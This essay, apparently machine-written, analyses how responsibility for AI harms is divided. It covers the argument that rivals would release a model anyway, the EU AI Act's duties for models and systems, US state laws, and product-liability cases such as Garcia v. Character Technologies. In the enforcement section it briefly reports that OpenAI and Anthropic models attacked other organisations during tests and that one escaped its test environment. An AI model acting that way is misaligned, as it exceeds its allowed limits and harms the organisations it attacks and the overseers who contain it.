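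These conditions now matter in practice. "Highly capable" means, roughly, able to replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. But *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes leading American developers as often only a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore struggle to find clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

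Under the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another leading developer produces a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and judge that lowering the requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

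Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. But the clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's clause requires better evidence about rivals than Anthropic's policy does, because a rival's system must already exist, while Anthropic may also consider rival models it expects. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of harmful requests, OpenAI's could drop from stopping 99% to stopping 30% without breaking the promise. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition is much harder to check.

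### Is the substitute equivalent?

The argument holds only if the substitute works as well for the people who might do harm with it. A government's hackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and build a harness for it, so they may lose little if another company keeps a similar model private, but a teenager with an old laptop may lose a great deal. Price also matters because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make.

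Small differences in reliability can also become large ones over a long task. Two models that get each step right 99% and 95% of the time look similar on short tests. But on a task with 20 independent steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the first model succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%. This may help explain why DeepSeek V4-Pro did relatively worse on the UK AI Security Institute's long hacking tests than on its short ones.

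Even a good substitute doesn't remove the effect of releasing a capability before it arrives. Suppose a capability would cause harm at a rate h per week if a developer released it. If the developer withholds it, there is a probability p that a rival supplies a substitute after L weeks, which causes a fraction e as much harm per week. Over T weeks, the release adds

hT − p × e × h × (T − L).

If T is 52 weeks, and a substitute is 90% likely to arrive after 17 weeks and would do 80% as much harm, the release adds the equivalent of about 27 weeks of harm at the full rate, just over half the year's total. The argument is correct only when p and e are close to 1 and L is close to zero. This calculation assumes that the rate of harm is constant and that a rival's model would add no harm once the developer's was available. If defenders use the delay to fix weaknesses, withholding the model prevents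 more harm than the formula shows.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders about four months to look for vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived. Someone in April 2026 could have correctly predicted that a substitute would appear and still been wrong to conclude that the restriction would change nothing.

### Does the substitute arrive independently?

The values of p and L have to describe what would happen if the developer withheld its model. Releasing the model can make the substitute arrive sooner, because rivals can train on its answers, copy its methods, or raise money by promising to match it. A developer that forecasts a rival's progress assuming it will release its own model may be using an effect of the release to justify it.

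Leading developers believe they have this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data, published earlier in November, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the company had removed details of what was driving the speed-up partly because they might show others how to go faster. The details were also commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only motive. Still, if a company thinks its disclosures can speed up its rivals, it can't treat their progress as independent of its own actions.

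Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release a model because they expect the other to release something similar, both forecasts will come true, but neither shows what would have happened if both had waited.

### Five small steps

Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1%, and five developers, A to E, release models one after another. Each follows the rule that a release is acceptable if it raises the existing chance by no more than a tenth, and each release raises it by the full tenth.

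| Developer | Chance before the release | Chance after it | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% |
| B | 1.10% | 1.21% | 21% |
| C | 1.21% | 1.33% | 33% |
| D | 1.33% | 1.46% | 46% |
| E | 1.46% | 1.61% | 61% |

No developer adds more than 0.15 percentage points to the risk, but together they raise it by 61%. If each developer releases three models in a year and follows the same rule each time, the risk reaches 4.2%, more than four times its starting level.

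The risk grows because each developer counts its predecessors' additions as part of the existing risk. Real risks don't always accumulate like this, since a model worse than those already available may add nothing, and defenders may reduce the risk between releases. But examining only one release at a time doesn't show whether risks are accumulating. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to assess the absolute risk as well, which makes a growing total easier to notice but doesn't limit it.

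A fixed baseline and a shared limit would cap the total increase in risk. If the developers agreed that the risk must not rise above 1.2%, A could release its model, but B would exceed the limit and C, D and E would have almost no room left. Somebody would have to decide whether A deserved half the allowance for being first, and no single developer could decide that for the others.

### Bandits, torturers and a chemist

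Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone used it for language models. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who enter a village at lunchtime and each take one villager's plate of 100 beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so the next time each of them takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for his share of the total harm, however little he took from any one villager. The five developers are in a similar position, although each one's contribution would be measurable.

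Derek Parfit developed the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that increases the pain of 1,000 victims by an amount too small for them to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He reasoned the same way about two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. The same reasoning applies to two companies that release equally dangerous models on the same day.

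On Glover's and Parfit's view, a developer may be to blame even if its release makes no difference. But their cases don't show that any particular release is wrong. Torturers cause only pain, while most people use a model for harmless or valuable work, so someone still has to weigh the benefits of the whole set of releases against its risks. The cases also don't show how to divide the blame between a developer that leads and one that follows.

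In 1973 Bernard Williams described a case that resembles how some developers see themselves. George, an unemployed chemist, objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams used the case to question whether George's choice should depend only on the consequences. For a developer, the case suggests a better excuse than that someone else would supply the model anyway. The developer can say that its careful model will take the place of a careless one and so reduce the risk.

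The excuse that someone else would supply it anyway depends on which users would switch to a safer product. Ordinary customers might switch if it worked equally well, but an attacker would have good reason to stay with the careless supplier. A careful release may therefore protect an airline's passengers from bad advice but do little to stop the people most likely to attack the airline.

### Restraint alone and restraint together

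Developers are right that restraint can be expensive. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a long pause would soon reduce what it could spend on safety research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which a careless rival would avoid. A company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't easily check it. But if it is true, it also counts against the claim that one company's choices change nothing.

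These disadvantages are a reason to stay in the field, but a company can do that without releasing every capability to everyone. Anthropic has continued to compete while restricting Mythos to approved customers. The disadvantages also arise largely because rivals carry on, so the natural remedy is to get the rivals to slow down too.

Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both hold back a dangerous capability and at 1 if both release it. If only one releases it, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release and get 1 when they could have had 3. The replaceability argument explains why both release, but it isn't a reason to prefer that outcome. An agreement that both could verify, or a law that applied to both, would serve them better. The public, whose losses aren't included in these numbers, might gain even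 more.

Several industry leaders called for something like this in 2026. In a September essay, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He also asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined a law that would add compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how far AI systems may be used to improve themselves. According to Mathur, the proposal would let regulators block training inside a company as well as commercial releases. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first.

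Outside evaluators matter to such an agreement because each company needs some assurance that the others are keeping to it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said there was an urgent need to improve safety across the sector and to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

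Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models too. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay equals roughly an eighth to a quarter of that gap. One company can evidently hold back somewhat on its own, but it couldn't repeat such a delay many times without losing its lead.

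One reason to be cautious about a leading company's call for a slower pace is that slowing everyone equally would keep the leaders in front. Another is that METR found Anthropic speeding up during the months when Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. A company that would prefer to leave the race might behave like this, but so might one that wanted only its rivals to slow down. Rules that outsiders enforce on every company, including Anthropic, would work whichever explanation is right.

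An agreement limited to American companies would also leave out many of the most likely substitutes. Chinese developers made GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and anyone can keep using weights that are already public. Such an agreement could delay capabilities that only the leading laboratories have, but it would do little about those that open-weight models already provide.

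## How statutes divide duties between model makers and product makers

A law can bind foreign developers who would never join an agreement among American companies, as long as they want to sell where it applies. The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies an AI model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It gives model makers one set of duties and system makers another, and whether the strictest rules apply to a system depends on what the system is for. American states have instead placed duties on a few very large companies.

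### Two sets of duties

According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model is not an AI system on its own. This agrees with the narrow definition that Sun and colleagues propose. The company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name is its "provider", so a developer is usually the provider of a model and an integrator is usually the provider of a system. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model is the provider of both and has both sets of duties.

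The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list all those tasks, so the European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, uses a proxy. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with ten times as much computation, but only to transcribe speech, isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else well.

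Article 53 sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell integrators what the model can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate other models that are as capable as the most advanced ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever purpose the provider sells the model for.

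Purpose matters much more for systems than for models. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Its provider must manage its risks, check the data, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

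A general chatbot is hard to classify this way because its provider may not describe any particular use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the view that users define the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT, since they decide what to do with it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more weight on how the provider presents the product. If a provider advertises a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. The draft isn't binding, and it still lets a provider avoid the high-risk category by describing the product carefully, without restricting what the underlying model can do.

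Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider then stops being that system's provider. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

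### A third of the original training

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model, rather than a system, becomes the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the answer depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

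A new provider's duties, such as writing documentation and summarising training data, are mostly limited to its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also has the Article 55 duties.

Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The altered version of Qwen 2 that Howard describes took about 0.03% of the original training time, roughly a thousandth of the Commission's threshold. Removing trained refusals can also take very little fine-tuning, and a new harness or system prompt doesn't count as modifying the model. If three companies in a row each added 30% of the original computation, none would seem to reach the threshold, although together they would have nearly doubled the computation used to train the model.

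The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It chose computation because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it wanted most of them to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. It also reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is reasonable for developers of models with systemic risk, who already have to assess how people might misuse them. Developers of other models have no such duty under Article 55, so nobody may have to consider what a small but harmful modification would do.

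A test triggered by any change in a model's behaviour would be worse, because it would cover every airline that fine-tunes a model on its own customer messages. A narrower rule for people who deliberately remove safeguards would catch the most worrying cases while burdening fewer businesses. Such a rule would be compatible with the Commission's underlying question of whether a change significantly alters systemic risk.

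### A tool for screening job applicants

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, so it is general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk. A software firm with ten employees fine-tunes the model on 20,000 CVs, or about 20 million tokens. It then adds an interface that ranks job applicants and sells the tool to employers.

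Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. The firm hasn't changed the number of parameters, so its fine-tuning used about 20 million tokens ÷ 15 trillion tokens, or one part in 750,000, of the original computation. It would need 5 trillion tokens, equivalent to 5 billion CVs, to reach a third of the original computation, so it is not the provider of a new model.

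It is, however, the provider of a high-risk system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if employers mainly rely on its scores, but one that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) adds that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

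| Step | Who acts | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights | Developer | Copyright policy and public summary of training data |
| Fine-tuning on CVs | Software firm | None as a model provider |
| Selling the tool | Software firm | All the duties of a high-risk system's provider, from 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking applicants | Employer | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and inform applicants, from 2 December 2027 |

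The developer has few duties because the Act exempts free, open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation rules, including the duty to inform integrators. The Commission holds that a licence qualifies only if it places almost no restrictions on use, so a developer that prohibited the use of its model in recruitment would lose the exemption and have to document the model for integrators. By contrast, the provider of a finished system can avoid the duty to help later providers by forbidding high-risk uses.

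The software firm thus has to show that its tool works properly, even though it may know little about the model inside it. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, which could address this problem. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. But a firm can download a model's weights from a public website without contacting the developer, so it is unclear how the two would reach an agreement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a European regulation think tank, notes that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026.

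Nobody has to test the original model for abilities unrelated to recruitment, such as writing malicious code, because the developer is below the systemic-risk threshold and the software firm is responsible only for its own tool. Nobody has to monitor what other people do with the downloaded weights either.

Mayer Brown explains that the high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027, will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the firm sells its screening tool before then and does not significantly change the design, the firm and private employers using the tool may never have high-risk duties for that version. Employers must still obey discrimination and data protection law.

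Suppose the employer asks a general chatbot to rank the applicants instead of buying the tool. If the chatbot's provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the system's purpose and takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. If the provider had advertised the chatbot for any office task, the system may have been high-risk already, in which case the chatbot's provider has those duties. The employer's action and the risk to applicants are the same in both cases.

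Duties become harder to assign when the system chooses its own steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when a deployer starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. A screening agent that searched the web for information about applicants and wrote to their former employers might not fit any of these assumptions well. The model's developer would know most about how the model tends to act, the software firm about the tools the agent can use, and the employer about the applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose information is enough when so many parties share responsibility.

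### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that carries out evaluations had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

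National authorities will supervise most systems, including the screening tool. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises models and the systems that developers build on their own models. When a company builds a product on another developer's model, the product and the model therefore usually have different regulators.

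The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq). Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, which suggests that many providers were not yet meeting even this relatively simple duty.

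In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

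The Act may not cover such incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On the official's reading, the Commission could act after a break-in, but the Act couldn't require the precautions that would have kept the model contained, because the duty starts only when the model escapes.

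### Compensation for defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) entitles injured people to compensation for some kinds of harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, whereas the AI Act itself gives no such right. The directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Judges can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

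Under the directive, a model built into an app is a component. If an app tells a patient to take a dangerous dose because of a defect in its language model, the patient can claim from the app's maker, and also from the model's developer if the defective model made the app defective. Each can be liable for the whole amount. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can also become a manufacturer. The one-third test doesn't determine who has made a substantial modification, because the Commission expressly limited its guidelines to the AI Act.

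There is an exception for free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the injured person can still claim from that company, but not from the volunteers who wrote the software. A developer that releases open weights to attract customers for its other services would find it harder to rely on this exception.

The directive would do little for the rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and lost earnings don't create a claim by themselves, so the applicant would need to rely on employment law.

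Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they could. People in different countries may therefore at first have different rights against the same developer.

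### American laws for the largest developers

California took a different approach in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The duty to send summaries covers some of the period before a product exists. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

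New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on the largest developers. A company can't avoid such laws by giving its products narrow purposes. But they place no duties on the ten-person software firm, or on a small developer whose model is nearly as capable as last year's best.

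The White House chose a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI under which the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has already hired outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. But no court can enforce the accord, it doesn't bind companies that didn't sign, and a signatory could leave if it came to see the safeguards as too expensive.

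### Duties by purpose, by model and by company

When integrators can easily switch models, duties based on purpose work best. If the screening firm replaces its open-weight model with a rival's, it still has to show that the new version ranks applicants properly, and the employer still has to oversee it. Evaluators also know what to test for, such as whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently. This supports Wang and colleagues' case for regulating uses.

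But purpose-based duties do little about people who use a model for something no seller intended. To address risks such as a model writing exploits or helping to make a biological weapon, somebody has to examine the model itself. Model-based duties ensure this for every sufficiently large model, whichever company makes it. But a fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 10²⁴ in two years. A model with that capability would then fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold without being any less dangerous. The Commission could designate such models individually, but its small staff would have more of them to assess each year.

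Assigning duties by company works best before a capability has spread. The largest developers usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and a law aimed at them can cover their internal tests and security as well as what they sell. Once smaller companies offer the same capability, a revenue threshold exempts many of the suppliers that an attacker might choose. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these suppliers, but also many small companies whose models add no risk.

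The EU's newest ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies regardless of the product's purpose, the model's size or the company's revenue. Mayer Brown notes that it covers both systems built to produce such images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. The provider of a general image generator must therefore take those measures, whichever model it uses. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

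A ban like this suits outputs that are wrong wherever they appear. It would be harder to write one for exploits, because hospitals need them to test their own networks. The ban also applies to systems rather than models, so under Recital 97 a developer that publishes only an image model's weights may fall outside it.

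## How courts treat the makers of general components

The AI Act and the American laws on the largest developers don't compensate anyone, so an injured person usually has to sue under older rules that judges developed for suppliers of products such as car seats, video recorders and guns. Few courts have applied these rules to language models, and those in America have mostly decided whether a case may go ahead, not who has to pay.

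### The component-parts rule

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's influential summary of case law, sets out the American rule for companies whose parts end up in other companies' products. A supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

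The supplier of a sound component isn't liable merely because somebody put it into a bad product. According to the Restatement's commentary, such liability would force the supplier to scrutinise products it had no role in developing, which is close to Ng's point about motors. But generality is not itself a defence, so a motor that catches fire is defective even if it could go into many different machines.

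Applied to an airline's assistant, the rule would probably work as follows.

| Situation | The developer's position |
|---|---|
| The model tends to encourage self-harm in any product | Liable if a court counts the tendency as a defect and it causes the harm |
| The integrator's system prompt makes a sound model pose as a doctor | Not liable |
| The developer's engineers helped to design that pose | Possibly liable, for substantial participation |
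| The integrator trained its own model with methods the developer had published | Not liable, because the developer supplied no component |

The first row is the hardest to apply because it is unclear what makes a model defective. A brake that doesn't stop the car is clearly defective, but every general model gives some bad answers. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the developer could have trained the model differently at an acceptable cost.

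It is unclear whether a model behind an API counts as a component. An integrator that sends questions to a developer's computers receives answers rather than a part, and American product liability law mostly doesn't cover services. A developer that releases its weights gives integrators the model itself. The rule for component makers may therefore fit open-weight developers more easily, although they have less control over how their models are used.

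### Google and Character.AI

The best-known attempt to apply the rule to a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists.

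Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. In 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

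Google argued that the complaint didn't identify any part of the app that Google had supplied, but on 21 May 2025 the court let the claim against Google proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough for liability, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google supplied anything. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson's denial that the company created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

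The court distinguished supplying a component from publishing an idea. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google had supplied no component. The court cited an earlier case in which a generic drug manufacturer had copied other companies' labels, which didn't make those companies its suppliers. By this reasoning, developers who publish research aren't responsible for the products of competitors who learn from it.

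But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed its own technology and provided the computing infrastructure. The court thought such considerable involvement could amount to substantial participation. It contrasted this with a ruling that a company's collaboration with the carmaker Saturn on designing car seats wasn't enough. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner. The characters stuttered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted they were real people.

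The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text, and its internal reports could support an inference that it knew the app was defective. The court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held that Twitter hadn't aided a terrorist attack by letting ISIS use its platform like everyone else. On this reasoning, a developer that sends engineers to build a customer's product is more exposed to such a claim than one that offers every customer the same API.

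Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. It also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. It dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

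Law professor Eric Goldman criticises nearly all of this in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He fears that developers who let others build on their models could become strictly liable for the results, and so might offer only their own products. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app says.

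His fear about developers goes somewhat beyond the ruling, which still requires a defective component or substantial participation. Google's alleged involvement was also unusually close. But his fear is partly justified, because if a human-like manner counts as a defect, many general models may have it. Developers train them to hold natural conversations.

The court didn't need to decide whether this manner came from the model or from the system around it. Character Technologies might have produced the stutter by training the model or by writing it into each character's description. Garcia's lawyers could have tested which by running the same model without the descriptions. If the stutter disappeared, a developer in Google's position would have a much better defence. The lack of an age check, by contrast, is plainly a flaw in the system, and a model's maker would normally be liable for it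 only if the maker had helped to design the app.

No higher court reviewed these questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judge refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, and Mondaq reports that the case settled before she reached the merits. Other judges can follow the order if they find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

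### AlienChat's prompts

A Chinese court has gone further against a company that built on someone else's model. China Daily reports that AlienChat, a companion app, ran on an overseas AI model. The two people responsible for it were integrators, although the press calls them developers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

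In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two developers of an AI chat app to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for producing pornographic material for profit. The OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, says the court found that they had intentionally changed the app's prompts to generate obscene content. They were convicted even though another company's model wrote the text.

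This result is consistent with the component-parts rule, although the case was criminal and China doesn't apply that rule. The court looked at the part of the system the defendants controlled and at what they were trying to make it do. It didn't have to decide whether the model's developer was also at fault.

The convictions may be overturned on appeal. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court opened an appeal hearing in January 2026 and adjourned it to wait for expert opinions on the technology. MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) describes disputes over basic technical issues. If the experts found that the model would have produced much the same content without the altered prompts, the defendants would have a stronger argument. In May, the OECD's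 *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) still described the defendants as convicted.

A civil case suggests that Chinese courts may be more lenient when a provider hasn't tried to produce the offending output. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (Song and Wang, 2026) describes a man who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and repeated it after he objected. The court found the provider, which had also developed the model, not liable. The case is only loosely comparable to AlienChat's, though, because a false answer about a campus is much less serious than AlienChat's offence.

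### Video recorders, guns and internet connections

American courts have often had to decide whether the supplier of a useful product is liable when customers use it illegally. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy their films. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It held that selling copying equipment doesn't make the seller responsible for customers' copyright infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful use. Most people were using the Betamax to record programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful.

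In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music, and earned more from advertising when people shared more files. The court held that a company that distributes something with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. It added that failing to filter out pirated files wouldn't by itself prove that aim if the software had substantial lawful uses.

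*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned guns that American dealers had sold to traffickers supplying Mexican cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, with an exception for makers that knowingly break certain laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's complaint didn't plausibly show this. Continuing to sell guns in the ordinary way did not amount to aiding illegal sales, even if the makers knew that some dealers were breaking the law.

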